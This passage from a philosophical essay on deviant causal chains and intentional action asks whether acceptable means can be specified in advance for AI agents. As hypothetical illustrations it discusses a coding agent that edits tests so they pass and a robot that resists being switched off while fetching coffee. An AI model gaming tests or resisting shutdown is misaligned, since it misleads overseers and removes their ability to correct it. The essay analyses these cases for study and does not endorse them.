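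So the definition does not by itself distinguish the two routes to death. We can make it do so by assigning a lower value to a death caused by pigs. If that death has a value of zero, firing is worth 60 when the act of firing has no disutility, and guaranteeing the death by bullet is enough to match that value. But this requires writing the gunman's preference about routes into his utility beforehand, because the definition cannot supply it.

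The definition also does not separate acceptable means from unacceptable ones. In another example from the paper, a robot has to fetch coffee, and its plan includes resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. Under the definition, the robot resists intentionally, since resisting is a step towards getting the coffee.

### Testing for intention by changing the situation

The definition may be more useful for finding out what a system is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* includes a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. One example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put a coin in front of the agent, it kept going towards the far right, which suggests that it had not been heading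 there to get the coin.

An engineer could try something similar with a coding agent that has edited a test. She could run the agent again with the tests set to pass whatever it does. If the agent now leaves the test alone, it probably made the original edit to get the test to pass. If it edits the test anyway, it may have judged that the test was wrong.

Such experiments can mislead, because fixing an outcome may change other things too. The paper reports that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. The paper suggests instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that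 the new wording may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

### Earlier and later definitions

The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under the 2018 definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have performed the action had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. The full definition also requires that the outcome be the best one the action could produce. *The Reasons that Agents Act* objects with the case of an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when a user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm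 intends that outcome and does not intend the ordinary watching it works to produce.

The 2018 definition also fails to distinguish death by the bullet from death caused by the pigs. The gunman fires because of how firing affects whether the man dies, and the man's death is the best outcome for the gunman, so the gunman intends it. This conclusion is correct, but it would be equally correct if the man had survived, since the definition does not require the intended outcome to occur.

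Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises a difficulty about the comparison such definitions rely on. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance. To test whether he intends the payout, we have to say how much he values a world in which the insurer pays although the plane never exploded. Ashton wonders whether the utility function then already contains information about causes. The gunman's case suggests that it sometimes must for the definition to give the right answer.

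Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a very similar definition to distinguish deception from accidental misleading. Under that definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The paper applies this to an algorithm's design by considering which outcomes are the reason for the algorithm's structure.

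*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) instead draws on legal theory, including a test by which an agent intends the effects without which, as she sees it when she acts, the action would be a failure. This test handles the stampede better than the causal model did. The gunman would not have thought his shot a failure just because no pigs ran, so he did not intend them to run. He would have thought it a failure if the man had lived, so he intended the death. But the test covers only what he intended when he fired, not whether he then brought about the death in the right way.

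*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a commitment with a target, a priority and a condition for how long it remains in force. The target may be something to bring about, preserve, avoid or respect. A designer could therefore give the coding agent a standing commitment to leave the tests unchanged, alongside its commitment to make them pass.

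## Conditions requiring the agent to control the movement

Comparing events with the agent's plan does little to explain what goes wrong with Davidson's climber, because he has no plan for how his wish should move his fingers. The problem seems to be that he has lost control of his hands. A definition of action could therefore say that an intention causes a movement in the right way when the agent controls the movement, but it would be circular, because controlling one's hands is already something an agent *does*.

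John Bishop turned this worry into a rule in his 1989 book *Natural Agency*. As Keil quotes it, a causal analysis of action has to avoid "any reference to actions, agent-causation, exercises of control, and the like". (Agent-causation is causation by a person, as opposed to causation by events such as the onset of a desire.) Under this rule, causal theorists may use such words, including "guidance", only after explaining them in terms of events and their effects. Keil thinks that many proposals ignore the rule, including one by Adams, who required that the agent's "feedback control loop" stay unbroken until the agent's part in the action is over.

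### Leaving it to neuroscience

Goldman proposed in 1970 to leave the problem to scientists. He held that wants and beliefs cause intentional action in a "characteristic" way, and that it was unfair to expect a philosopher to describe it, since that would take extensive knowledge of the nervous system. The climber's fingers presumably do not open in that way, so his case would not count as action.

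Before neuroscientists can look for what is characteristic of intentional movements, someone has to tell them which movements are intentional. For Keil, we must therefore sort the cases before we can look for a physiological property that the deviant ones share. There may be no such property, because nerves, a cramp or a sneeze could each open the climber's hand, and a physiologist might find nothing they have in common except that philosophers class them together.

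Mele described a kind of agent for which Goldman's proposal would work. Any interference with the normal guidance of such an agent's movement shuts down the system that controls the muscles. If a climber of this kind lost his nerve, he would not perform the action of dropping his partner, and a physiologist could in principle detect the shutdown. Mele left it open whether people are like this.

More recently, Wayne Wu has tried to supply some of the scientific detail. A person about to act usually has many things she could act on and many ways of acting on each, and she has to settle on one pairing. Wu argues that her intention does this by directing her attention, and that she controls what she does when the intention sets up an "appropriate" link between what she attends to and how she responds. Shepherd objects that the word "appropriate" hides the original problem, because an intention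 could direct attention by a deviant route, just as it can move a hand by one. He also doubts that a link found in human beings would hold for every kind of agent. A coding agent, for instance, has no nerves or muscles, so a definition in terms of human physiology would not apply to it.

### No gap between intention and movement

In the climber's case, his nervousness comes between the intention and the movement. Myles Brand concluded in 1984 that a causal theory must leave no "causal space" for anything of this kind. The intention has to be the immediate cause of the first bodily event that leads to the movement, which excludes the climber's case.

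Keil replies that requiring a direct cause excludes far too much, because a gap between intention and movement does not normally stop the movement from being intentional. Suppose a woman on a diving board decides to jump, feels her heart race, and jumps a second later. Her jump was intentional. Brand might answer that she still had the intention when she jumped and that it caused the jump directly. But the climber may also still have his intention when his hands open, so Brand would have to say why hers counts as the direct cause and his does not. Bishop doubted whether the idea of an immediate cause makes sense at all. Between any two points on a line there is another, and if causal processes are continuous in the same way, no event is next to any other.

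In 1983 John Searle proposed that the content of the intention must remain effective throughout. The climber's intention starts a process and then seems to have no further effect, while his nervousness causes the rest. But if this condition applied to everything that follows the movement, nobody would ever have shot anyone intentionally. As Keil points out, a gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the gun.

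One could restrict Searle's condition to the movement itself, but then it is unclear what "effective" means. If the intention only has to keep causing the movement, the climber may satisfy the condition, because his intention may keep him nervous until he has lost his grip on the rope. If the agent has to control the movement throughout, the condition violates Bishop's rule.

### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

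Christopher Peacocke and Bishop developed the more promising idea that when someone acts, the movement depends on exactly what they intend. Bishop's condition is roughly that if the agent's intention had been different, the behaviour would have differed correspondingly, over a wide enough range of differences. The climber doesn't meet this condition, because his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way if he had intended to open only his left hand or to let the rope out slowly.

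The condition satisfies Bishop's rule, since it refers only to intentions, behaviour and what would have happened. But it goes beyond what Davidson allowed himself. For Davidson, one event causes another however we describe them, whereas this condition depends on what the agent intends to do. Keil therefore sets it aside as unusable for a theory like Davidson's. A causal theorist who is willing to disagree with Davidson on this point can still adopt it.

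Peacocke required a one-to-one correlation between differences in the intention and differences in the movement. Erasmus Mayr tested this requirement with Scott Sehon's example of a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and does. His arm might have moved at exactly the same speed if he had aimed for 69 or 71, because nobody's control is that fine, but he still moved it intentionally.

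Bishop's "wide enough range" allows for the pitcher, but Mayr describes a harder case. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, and cannot do it faster, slower or one ear at a time. Another man cannot wiggle his ears, but his intention to do so happens to set them wiggling by some deviant route. In both cases, the movement depends on the intention only in that the ears would have stayed still without it, so sensitivity does not distinguish the two cases. Shepherd replies that the difference appears when we ask the two men to do it again.

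Shepherd also thinks sensitivity is not necessary. He imagines an agent who could carry out her plan well in many circumstances but would fail if the plan were even slightly different. Her position is precarious, but she seems to be in control as long as she sticks to the plan.

### When someone else moves your body

Peacocke himself found a case that sensitivity does not exclude. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and decides to stimulate her nerves so that her body does exactly what she intends. The patient's movements are fully sensitive to her intentions, but Peacocke denied that they are her actions, because an agent must originate what she does. He excluded the case by stipulating that the route from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions.

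Ruling out every causal route that runs through another person's intentional action excludes too much, as Bishop showed with a second story. Some of a patient's nerves are connected by wires, which an assistant intentionally holds together. The route from the patient's intention to her movement therefore runs through the assistant's intentional action. But it seems that the patient is moving her own arm and the assistant is only standing in for a piece of nerve.

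Bishop thought that feedback explains the difference. When we reach for a cup, signals about the position of the arm return to the brain, which uses them to correct the movement. In the assistant's case these signals still reach the patient. In the neurophysiologist's case they go to the neurophysiologist, if they go to anyone. Bishop added this to his definition and called the result the "Final Breakthrough". According to *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, which sets out the definition and argues against it, a person performs a basic intentional action (one that she does not perform by doing something else) if and only if:

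1. She has a basic intention to do it.
2. This intention causes behaviour of the right kind, through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition.
3. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to *her* central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

In one of two counterexamples, the neurophysiologist passes the feedback on to the patient. Both brains now receive it, so clause 3 no longer distinguishes this case from the assistant's. Bishop cannot object that a person is unable to relay signals, because the assistant relays them in the other direction.

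In the other counterexample, mirrors and fake images show the patient what looks like her own arm, and she uses what she sees to try to control the real one. The arm moves as she intended only by luck, even though her intention caused the movement, the mechanism was sensitive, and the feedback reached her brain. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but he would then have to say what it is for information to come from a thing in the right way, and causal theories of perception and knowledge have deviant chains too. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, repeats a case of Peacocke's in which the scent of some redwood trees makes a drugged man hallucinate redwoods that happen to look just like the ones around him.

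### Causation in virtue of content

In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser defends a condition he first proposed in 2007. Under this condition, a movement is a basic action only if the agent's mental state causes and explains it *in virtue of the state's content*, that is, because of what the state is about. The climber's intention is about loosening his hold, but it causes his hands to open by making him nervous, and the nervousness is not about loosening anything. So his hands do not open in virtue of what he intended.

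One difficulty is that every action involves nerve signals and muscle contractions, which are not about anything either. Schlosser answers that these belong to a lower level of explanation, and that an interruption counts only at the level where we ordinarily explain what people do. That level includes intentions, actions and states such as nervousness.

Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks that no general criterion is needed, objected that the explanation of an ordinary action also includes parts that are not responses to the content of the agent's wish. When he kicks a ball, for example, many of his leg movements are not responses to the content of his wish to kick it. Schlosser replied that these movements are parts of the kick, and a part of an action cannot be its cause. They therefore do not interrupt the causal path from the intention to the kick.

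That seems right about kicking, but Schlosser accepts that he would have a problem if somebody found a normal action in which the route *did* pass through a state without content, at the ordinary level. One candidate is a weightlifter who can get the bar off the floor only because her intention to lift gives her a rush of excitement. Schlosser could reply that the intention also produces the lift directly and that the excitement only adds strength. But then he would need a way to tell a state that helps an intention along from a state that takes over from it.

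In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci disputes the verdict on the climber, arguing that the content of the intention does explain what happened. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have made the man nervous, and a rush of affection for someone at home would not have loosened his grip. It is no coincidence that the thought of killing his partner unnerves a half-decent person, or that a nervous person's hand slips.

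Di Nucci is right that the climber's nervousness depends on what he had in mind, though not on the part that matters, which is the movement he intended. If he had intended to cut the rope with a knife, he would have been just as nervous, and his hands might have slipped in the same way. One can defend Schlosser's condition by saying that the content has to explain why *this* movement occurred and not another, although this brings it close to Bishop's condition.

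### Causes at the right level of detail

McDonnell reaches a similar diagnosis from a general principle about causation that he takes from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at anything red, sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The *proportional* cause of her pecking is the triangle's being red, which contains only as much detail as the effect required. It would be misleading to say that she pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one, or because it was coloured, since she would not have pecked at a blue one.

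According to McDonnell, the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerves the climber, and ropes and grips have nothing to do with it. The proportional cause of his nervousness is therefore a thought about harm in general, which does not match what his hands then did. The two seem to match, making the case look like an action, only if we describe the cause in more detail than the effect required.

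McDonnell himself raises a doubt about the principle. Most people would accept that drinking hemlock caused Socrates to die, although many other poisons would also have killed him. If only proportional causes are causes, much of what we ordinarily say about causes is false. If proportionality merely makes for better explanations, the climber's intention did cause his hands to open, and the case is still a counterexample. McDonnell avoids both problems by making no claim about the nature of causation and instead adding a clause to the theory of action that requires the causal connections in an action to be proportional.

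But the verdict on the climber then depends on what he fears. Suppose that since an old accident he has dreaded loosening a rope, but can think calmly about killing his partner in any other way. The proportional cause of his nervousness is now the thought of loosening the rope, which matches what his hands did. McDonnell grants that the nervousness caused the slip. McDonnell's condition therefore does not exclude this climber, even though he has no more control over his hands than Davidson's climber has.

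### Shepherd's definition

Shepherd quotes Timothy Williamson as saying that no attempt to solve the problem has worked, and claims that his own does. He begins with what it is to *have* control. A batter called Frankie, who has never hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. To measure his control, we keep his intention the same, vary the circumstances slightly and count how often he succeeds. The ball might come in a mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie might be slightly more tired. In another of Shepherd's examples, a man throws darts at a bullseye in 100 sets of circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. Each figure measures his control by a different standard of success.

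Because this account explains control as a rate of success, Shepherd can use it without breaking Bishop's rule. His definition of non-deviant causation, slightly simplified, is as follows. Behaviour in the service of a plan is non-deviantly caused on a particular occasion, relative to a comprehensive set of circumstances that includes the occasion, if and only if:

- (a) the behaviour matches the plan, or some part of it, to a degree that is within a sufficiently normal range for this agent across the set;
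- (b) it comes about by causal pathways that, whenever they occur, lead to that degree of match sufficiently often across the set;
- (c) the plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

Much depends on which circumstances are in the set. Shepherd's example is Tormund, who is both anxious and well rested. He mostly does badly if we hold his anxiety fixed and vary everything else, but mostly does well if we hold only his energy fixed. Shepherd's rule is to treat the actual occasion as "baptismal". We start from the circumstances as they were, including every relevant causal factor, and then work out how circumstances of that type might vary and with what probability.

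Clause (b) is meant to exclude the climber. Shepherd's earlier paper, *The Contours of Control*, considers a similar case, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the thought makes his hand shake so badly that he knocks it over by accident. Shaking hands do not generally produce the result a person intends.

### Counting stampedes

We can test the definition on the gunman with invented numbers. Suppose that nearly all his bullets go roughly where he aims, and that 80 of every 100 aimed shots kill the man. Occasionally he misses badly and frightens the pigs. The herd roams a whole valley, so only 2 of every 100 stampedes trample the man.

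The relevant part of the gunman's plan is its goal, the man's death. He reaches it about 80% of the time, which satisfies clause (a) whichever way the man dies. His plan made him fire, which satisfies clause (c). Only clause (b) distinguishes the two routes, because presumably 80 in 100 is often enough and 2 in 100 is not. So the definition gives the expected answer for both routes.

Suppose the pigs live in a small pen and the man is standing in it. The gunman still does not know about the pigs. Wherever they run, they are likely to run over the man, and 95 of every 100 stampedes kill him. The case now satisfies clause (b), and by a wider margin than the bullet did. By this definition, the gunman's bad miss causes the death non-deviantly, even though he still did not kill the man intentionally.

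If anything, Shepherd's rule for choosing the set requires this result, since the pen is part of the actual circumstances and is plainly relevant to who gets trampled. For a herd that roams, the rule leaves the answer open. We get something like 2 in 100 if we let the pigs' position vary across the valley, but we may get 95 if we let it vary by only a few yards from where they actually were. Shepherd says that we have to judge correctly what type of circumstances the agent is in, but the gunman's circumstances belong to both types. We also have to decide what counts as the same pathway, since we could describe it as "a stampede", which seldom kills the man in the valley, or as "a stampede towards the man", which usually does.

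The earlier paper instead considers which pathways are *normally responsible* for the agent's successes. This helps with a good marksman, who nearly always kills by bullet even with the pigs in the pen, but not with a bad one. Suppose 80 of a bad marksman's 100 shots go wide and start a stampede, which kills the man 76 times, while the other 20 are on course and kill him 16 times. The stampede then causes 76 of the 92 deaths, which makes it the normal pathway. The paper claims that no well-chosen set could make a deviant pathway normal. But one set it recommends, for measuring what it calls narrow control, keeps everything outside the agent constant, which would include the pigs.

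### Shepherd's replies

Shepherd's answers to objections suggest that he might accept the verdict about the pen. He imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin who can make only random movements. The angel intends to fall, and any movement will make it fall. Shepherd agrees that whatever it does is non-deviantly caused, because sometimes success is easy. He says much the same about a basketball player whose shots always bounce oddly on the rim and often go in. On this view, a strange route is not deviant if it is reliable in the circumstances.

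The angel, however, knows that it will fall and plans simply to make itself fall somehow, whereas the gunman's plan involves a bullet. Shepherd could appeal to this difference, since he writes elsewhere in the book that events are not under an agent's control unless the agent's plan represents them as helping it along. That would exclude the pigs, wherever they are. But then the match with the plan decides the case, not the rate of success, and we still need to know how close the match must be, since the goalkeeper's touch was not in the forward's plan either.

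Shepherd also considers an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time, by the same pathway as when she fails. He counts her successes as non-deviant because the success is unusual but the pathway is not. This is hard to reconcile with clause (b), which would have to treat 4 successes in 100 as enough in her case but 2 in 100 as too few in the case of the pigs. Clause (b) concerns how often a pathway succeeds, not how often the agent takes it, so it can't distinguish the cases on the ground that she always takes this pathway whereas a good marksman hardly ever starts a stampede.

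Shepherd wants a concept that is useful for theory, so a few odd verdicts are not necessarily a reason to reject it. The concept may well be useful for describing how reliably a machine does what it sets out to do, but it would not help the engineer whose coding agent edits the tests. Editing the tests makes them pass in practically all 100 variations, and if this was the agent's plan, the agent satisfies all three clauses. It also satisfies Bishop's condition, because if it had intended to write a different number into the test, it would have written that number.

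### Giving up on causes

Di Nucci thinks that philosophers should stop repairing the causal theory. He argues that the cases of the climber and the wild pigs puzzle us because the agent lacks control in both, so an account of action should start from control. He takes up Harry Frankfurt's notion of *guidance*, from a 1978 paper. For example, a driver coasting downhill does nothing because he is happy with the car's speed and direction. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to step in if something goes wrong. According to Frankfurt, a person's guidance of a movement while it happens makes it an action, whatever caused it.

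Di Nucci argues that adding detail to the agent's plan cannot replace control. If the gunman planned to kill his victim by hitting her in the chest, we can imagine that she is wearing a bullet-proof vest and the impact pushes her onto a knife. If he planned for that too, we can imagine another deviation. Even an exact match between the plan and what happens is not enough. Suppose Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero caught it halfway and steered it. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed her intentionally, or at all.

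Di Nucci's explanation is that Ian did not control the events that led directly to Jen's death, including the bullet. But nobody can correct an ordinary bullet in flight. If guidance requires the ability to intervene, no one who fires a gun guides the bullet, and Keil's objection to Searle also applies to Di Nucci. A referee raised a related case in which a gunman frightens the pigs on purpose so that they will trample the victim. He controls the herd no better than Bennett's gunman does, but it is tempting to say that he killed intentionally. Di Nucci answers that someone who thinks his plan will probably fail does not really intend the result. This answer does not cover a gunman who has good reason to expect success, such as one who knows about the pen.

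Di Nucci rejects only part of the causal theory. He accepts that actions have causes, that causal mechanisms may make up guidance, and that intentions may be among the causes. He denies that being caused by a mental state with matching content is either necessary or sufficient for something to be an action. Mele had replied to Frankfurt that the driver coasts because he wants or intends to coast. Di Nucci responds that the driver may intend only to get home and have no intention about coasting. He suggests that guidance may consist in dispositions to intervene and correct, but leaves a full account for elsewhere. A causal theorist could try to use the same dispositions to explain what "in the right way" means.

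Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, applies the second-agent problem from cases like the superhero's to a well-known argument about free will by Derk Pereboom. In Pereboom's story, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum begins to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he will decide to murder Ms. White. Pereboom assumes that Plum acts intentionally, though not freely. Buckareff argues that Plum does not even decide intentionally, because the causal path to his decision includes the intentions of people who can guarantee it. Bishop had likewise said that even if the neurophysiologist makes it his policy to match the patient's intentions, it is still up to him how her body moves.

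Buckareff adds that the second agent need not be present. A surgeon might implant a device that carries out a person's intentions whenever they match the surgeon's own. Buckareff holds that this would undermine the person's agency because the device acts on the surgeon's behalf. The maker of an artificial hand also builds a device that carries out other people's intentions, and wants it to do so, but nobody thinks the wearer's movements belong to the maker. The difference seems to be that the hand would close whatever the maker thought of the wearer's reasons.

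## What the failure to define non-deviance does and does not show

Each of the main definitions of non-deviance includes a case it should exclude, excludes a case it should include, or relies on a word such as "suitably" to make the distinction it was meant to explain. If the same is true of all the other definitions, step 1 of the reconstruction holds. Whether step 2 follows then depends on why the definitions failed. The engineer has reason to worry if they failed because nobody could ever state the right routes, but perhaps not if they failed because of something peculiar to the philosophers' project.

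### Blanks in the plan

Keil thinks the definitions failed because the information they need is missing from the agent's plan. He borrows from literary theory the idea that every novel contains blanks. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, whereas any real woman either has one or doesn't. A plan has blanks too. The gunman never thought about pigs, so his plan neither includes them nor rules them out. Any actual course of events fills in the blank, and some ways of filling it in are deviant.

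Strictly speaking, then, the stampede contradicts nothing in the gunman's plan. He assumed that things would go smoothly. Only afterwards can he replace that assumption with something definite and say that, *because the pigs intervened*, he did not kill the man intentionally. Keil concludes that a causal chain is deviant if it departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as the agent specifies it in retrospect. Keil insists that the agent is specifying the intention, not revising it. A gunman who said afterwards that he had never meant to kill anyone would be lying.

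Keil's account would explain well why attempts to define non-deviance have failed. A causal theory like Davidson's can use only mental states that exist early enough to cause the movement, so a definition built from them would have to find something in the plan that was never there. Keil's account also seems to supply what step 2 needs, because if we can say what is wrong with a route only after someone has taken it, we can't list all the wrong routes beforehand.

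At the end of his paper, however, Keil makes a concession that weakens this. He considers the objection that an agent looking back could say whatever he liked, and replies that the agent's state of mind while planning already fixed what he would have said if a being with perfect foreknowledge had told him about the complication. So the gunman's answer about the pigs isn't arbitrary, even though nobody asked him.

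So the gunman would have had an answer before he fired, if someone had asked him. The engineer still can't list routes that haven't occurred to her, though a general description might cover them. Nobody could have asked the gunman about the pigs because nobody expected them, but a coding agent that is about to edit a test already has that route in its plan, and somebody could ask the engineer about it first.

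Keil may be too confident that there is always one answer to find. Suppose the agent wants to delete an obsolete test. The engineer might agree if she hears this called "removing dead code" and refuse if she hears it called "deleting a test". In that case her dispositions are incomplete too, and asking her afterwards would not uncover a preference she had all along.

Keil considers whether there could be "stoic" intentions, which accept any incident as long as it helps to bring about the result. For someone with such an intention, no causal chain could be deviant. Keil thinks that nobody has one, because it would erase the difference between what we do and what happens to us. An engineer who tells an agent that she doesn't care how it gets the tests to pass probably doesn't have a stoic intention either, because there are methods she would object to but hasn't thought of.

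### Different criteria for different actions

Tännsjö (2009) argues in *On deviant causal chains* that philosophers don't need a general criterion. As Schlosser quotes him, each type of action "carries its own criteria of rightness with respect to causal chains". The climber's case depends on whether he controls his hands, but kicking a ball does not require the same control over every movement of the legs. "Bending it like Beckham", or curling the ball through the air as the English footballer David Beckham did, has other requirements. If Tännsjö is right, the failure to find a general criterion is no surprise, since one that suits letting go of a rope may not suit kicking a ball.

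Schlosser doubts that the cases differ in this way, since not every movement of a climber's hands has to respond to his intention either. Even a professional footballer, who has an ability that most of us lack, can't be sure that the ball will curl, but Schlosser thinks his own condition covers this. She intends a certain type of kick, and her body makes that kick because of what she intends. Whether the ball then curls is a separate question. He also complains that Tännsjö never says what the separate criteria are, only that we have "a clear enough feel" for them.

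The complaint is fair, and it limits what we can take from Tännsjö. If all we have is a feel for the criteria, that is a reason to let people judge cases as they come up, as step 4 recommends. But the idea is more useful to an engineer than it was to Tännsjö. Schlosser grants that a general solution is worth wanting mainly because it is economical, and that without one we might need particular solutions. The engineer wants only a condition for getting these tests to pass in this program. Nobody has found a condition that covers climbing, shooting and kicking, but that is little evidence about whether she can write hers. The difficulty returns if the agent takes on every kind of task, because then somebody has to write criteria for all of them.

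### The comparison with knowledge

In 1963, the year of Davidson's optimistic footnote, the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of them, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was true and justified, but it wasn't knowledge.

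The wild pigs case has the same structure. In each case something goes wrong (Jones doesn't get the job, the bullet misses), and then a second accident makes up for it, so the belief is still true or the intended result still happens. In both fields, some philosophers responded by adding conditions, and others found new counterexamples.

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls thinking, even as a student, that the search for such definitions was "a degenerating research programme". Someone would propose an analysis, someone else would find a counterexample, and the next version would add another epicycle, like the extra circles ancient astronomers added to their models of the planets to fit the observations. He did not feel that the definitions were getting closer to what people understand by the word being defined. He argues that if we carried such ramshackle definitions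 in our heads, the words would be almost unusable. He sees no reason to expect "know", "cause" or "mean" to have an analysis.

Williamson also thinks that action and knowledge correspond to each other. We try to fit our beliefs to the world, and when a belief fits because everything went well, and not by chance, we have knowledge. We try to fit the world to our desires, and when that succeeds because everything went well, we have acted. (*Knowing and believing, acting and intending*, a lecture summary from the Collège de France, has intention in place of desire.) Levy (2013), in *Intentional action first*, argues that many of the reasons for giving up on analysing knowledge also apply to intentional action, and suggests that both are basic. His later paper *Disjunctivism about Intending* reverses the usual order of explanation. It holds that someone who acts with the intention of waving is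 either waving intentionally or failing in some way to do so, and that these two cases share no inner state of intention. If that is right, causal theorists have been trying to define the simpler notion in terms of the more complicated one.

Shepherd rejects this approach, including Lucy O'Brien's argument that any analysis will be circular. If raising my arm is a movement caused by an intention, the intention is to raise my arm, which is what we wanted to explain. Shepherd replies that an intention may instead be directed at getting hold of some object, or at producing a stable pattern of behaviour, and that we can describe these without the notion of action. That seems to answer the charge of circularity, but we still need a definition that works.

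The comparison with knowledge has also produced cases on which philosophers disagree. Shepherd adapts one from Ernest Sosa, in which an archer called Robin shoots at a target around a bend. A strange wind pushes the arrow off course, and grazing a tree puts it back on. We are to suppose that the wind and the tree reliably cancel out in these circumstances. Sosa denies that such a shot succeeds in the right way, because the success has to *manifest* the archer's competence. He takes manifestation to be a basic relation that we grasp by intuition. Shepherd thinks that Robin hits the target intentionally, because the hit isn't a matter of luck if things always work this way there. A definition that satisfied either philosopher would therefore have a counterexample in the other's view. Some of the recorded failures may be of this kind, and these are better evidence of disagreement among philosophers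 than of limits on what anyone could write down.

If Williamson is right that non-deviance has no analysis, little follows about whether acceptable means can be specified in advance. Knowledge has no agreed definition either, but an examiner can still write a test that practically nobody will pass without knowing the road signs. If the test has fifty questions with four possible answers each, nobody will get them all right by guessing. Some people who know the signs will still fail because they are nervous.

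### Perhaps nobody has found it yet

It is also possible that a correct analysis exists but philosophers haven't found it. They are still looking, as the proposals of McDonnell and Shepherd show.

A long run of failures is weak evidence that a problem has no solution. After Newton and Leibniz, mathematicians worked with limits for well over a century before Cauchy and Weierstrass gave the kind of definition students learn today. Someone who reviewed the attempts in 1800 might have wrongly concluded that limits could not be defined.

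The two cases differ, though, because the mathematicians could replace a vague notion with any exact one that served their purpose. An analysis of non-deviance has to agree with the verdicts people already give, and if those verdicts have no sharp boundary, there may be no exact definition to find. Shepherd has some of the mathematicians' freedom because he builds a concept instead of describing an existing one. An engineer has even more, because her rule doesn't need to match how anyone uses a word.

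### Whether people must be following a rule

Most people agree about the climber and the pigs without having learned a definition, and they can sort new cases. Philosophers have argued about whether people who can do this must be following a rule that someone could in principle write down. They have argued mainly about moral concepts, which are closer to the engineer's problem than non-deviance is, since whether a means is acceptable is often partly a moral question.

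In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) denies that there has to be a rule. He thinks of a virtue such as kindness as an ability to perceive what a situation requires. Anyone who tried to turn it into a code would eventually meet a case in which applying the code mechanically seemed wrong. They need not have changed their mind, because no formula had ever captured their view.

In one of McDowell's examples, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. His concern for his friends explains what he did, but it would also explain helping a friend when he ought to have done something else. To act well, he has to see which fact about the situation matters most, and McDowell thinks that no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could tell him this.

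McDowell argues, against a common intuition, that we can go on in the same way from one case to the next without a rule. He uses an example of Wittgenstein's in which a pupil who has been adding 2 gets to 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything the pupil had written or said up to that point was compatible both with his going on correctly and with his doing this, so even an explicit rule doesn't keep anyone on track by itself. We continue the series alike because we share a sense of what is similar to what. McDowell argues that if we can rely on that sense in arithmetic, we can also rely on it for kindness, where we have no formula.

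He also points out that a child learns what kindness is from a few examples and some talk about them, and then copes with new cases. This is remarkable, but it is no less remarkable if we suppose that the child worked out a universal formula from those examples, because we would then have to explain how she found the right one.

Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is usually a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from a library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a cautious version of the view, on which there may be some moral principles but moral thought does not depend on them. On this view, principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not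 need, and they might lead us into error.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, take the opposite side. They begin with how much our moral judgments depend on plain descriptive information. We learn that someone broke a promise and think that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we change them back. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

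1. Two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect cannot differ in whether they are right.
2. We learn the word "right" from a limited number of acts and then apply it to new ones.
3. We could not do this if the acts it applies to had nothing descriptive in common, just as nobody could work out the rest of a random list of numbers from the first ten.
4. So there is a descriptive pattern, which someone could in principle state.

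This is compatible with what Dancy says about the book. A pattern can make the importance of one fact depend on others, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith are willing to accept that it does. But they reject the claim that right acts are "shapeless", meaning that the acts share no descriptive feature. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of that claim against them.

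McDowell would presumably say that upbringing changes what a child notices, so that she never has to find a pattern. But her brain is finite, so a complete description of how it responds to what she sees and hears would be a finite statement of what she is disposed to call kind. McDowell could object that this description would include her mistakes, and so would not be a statement of what *is* kind. That is true, but the same goes for the human judgments recommended in step 4 instead of a written rule.

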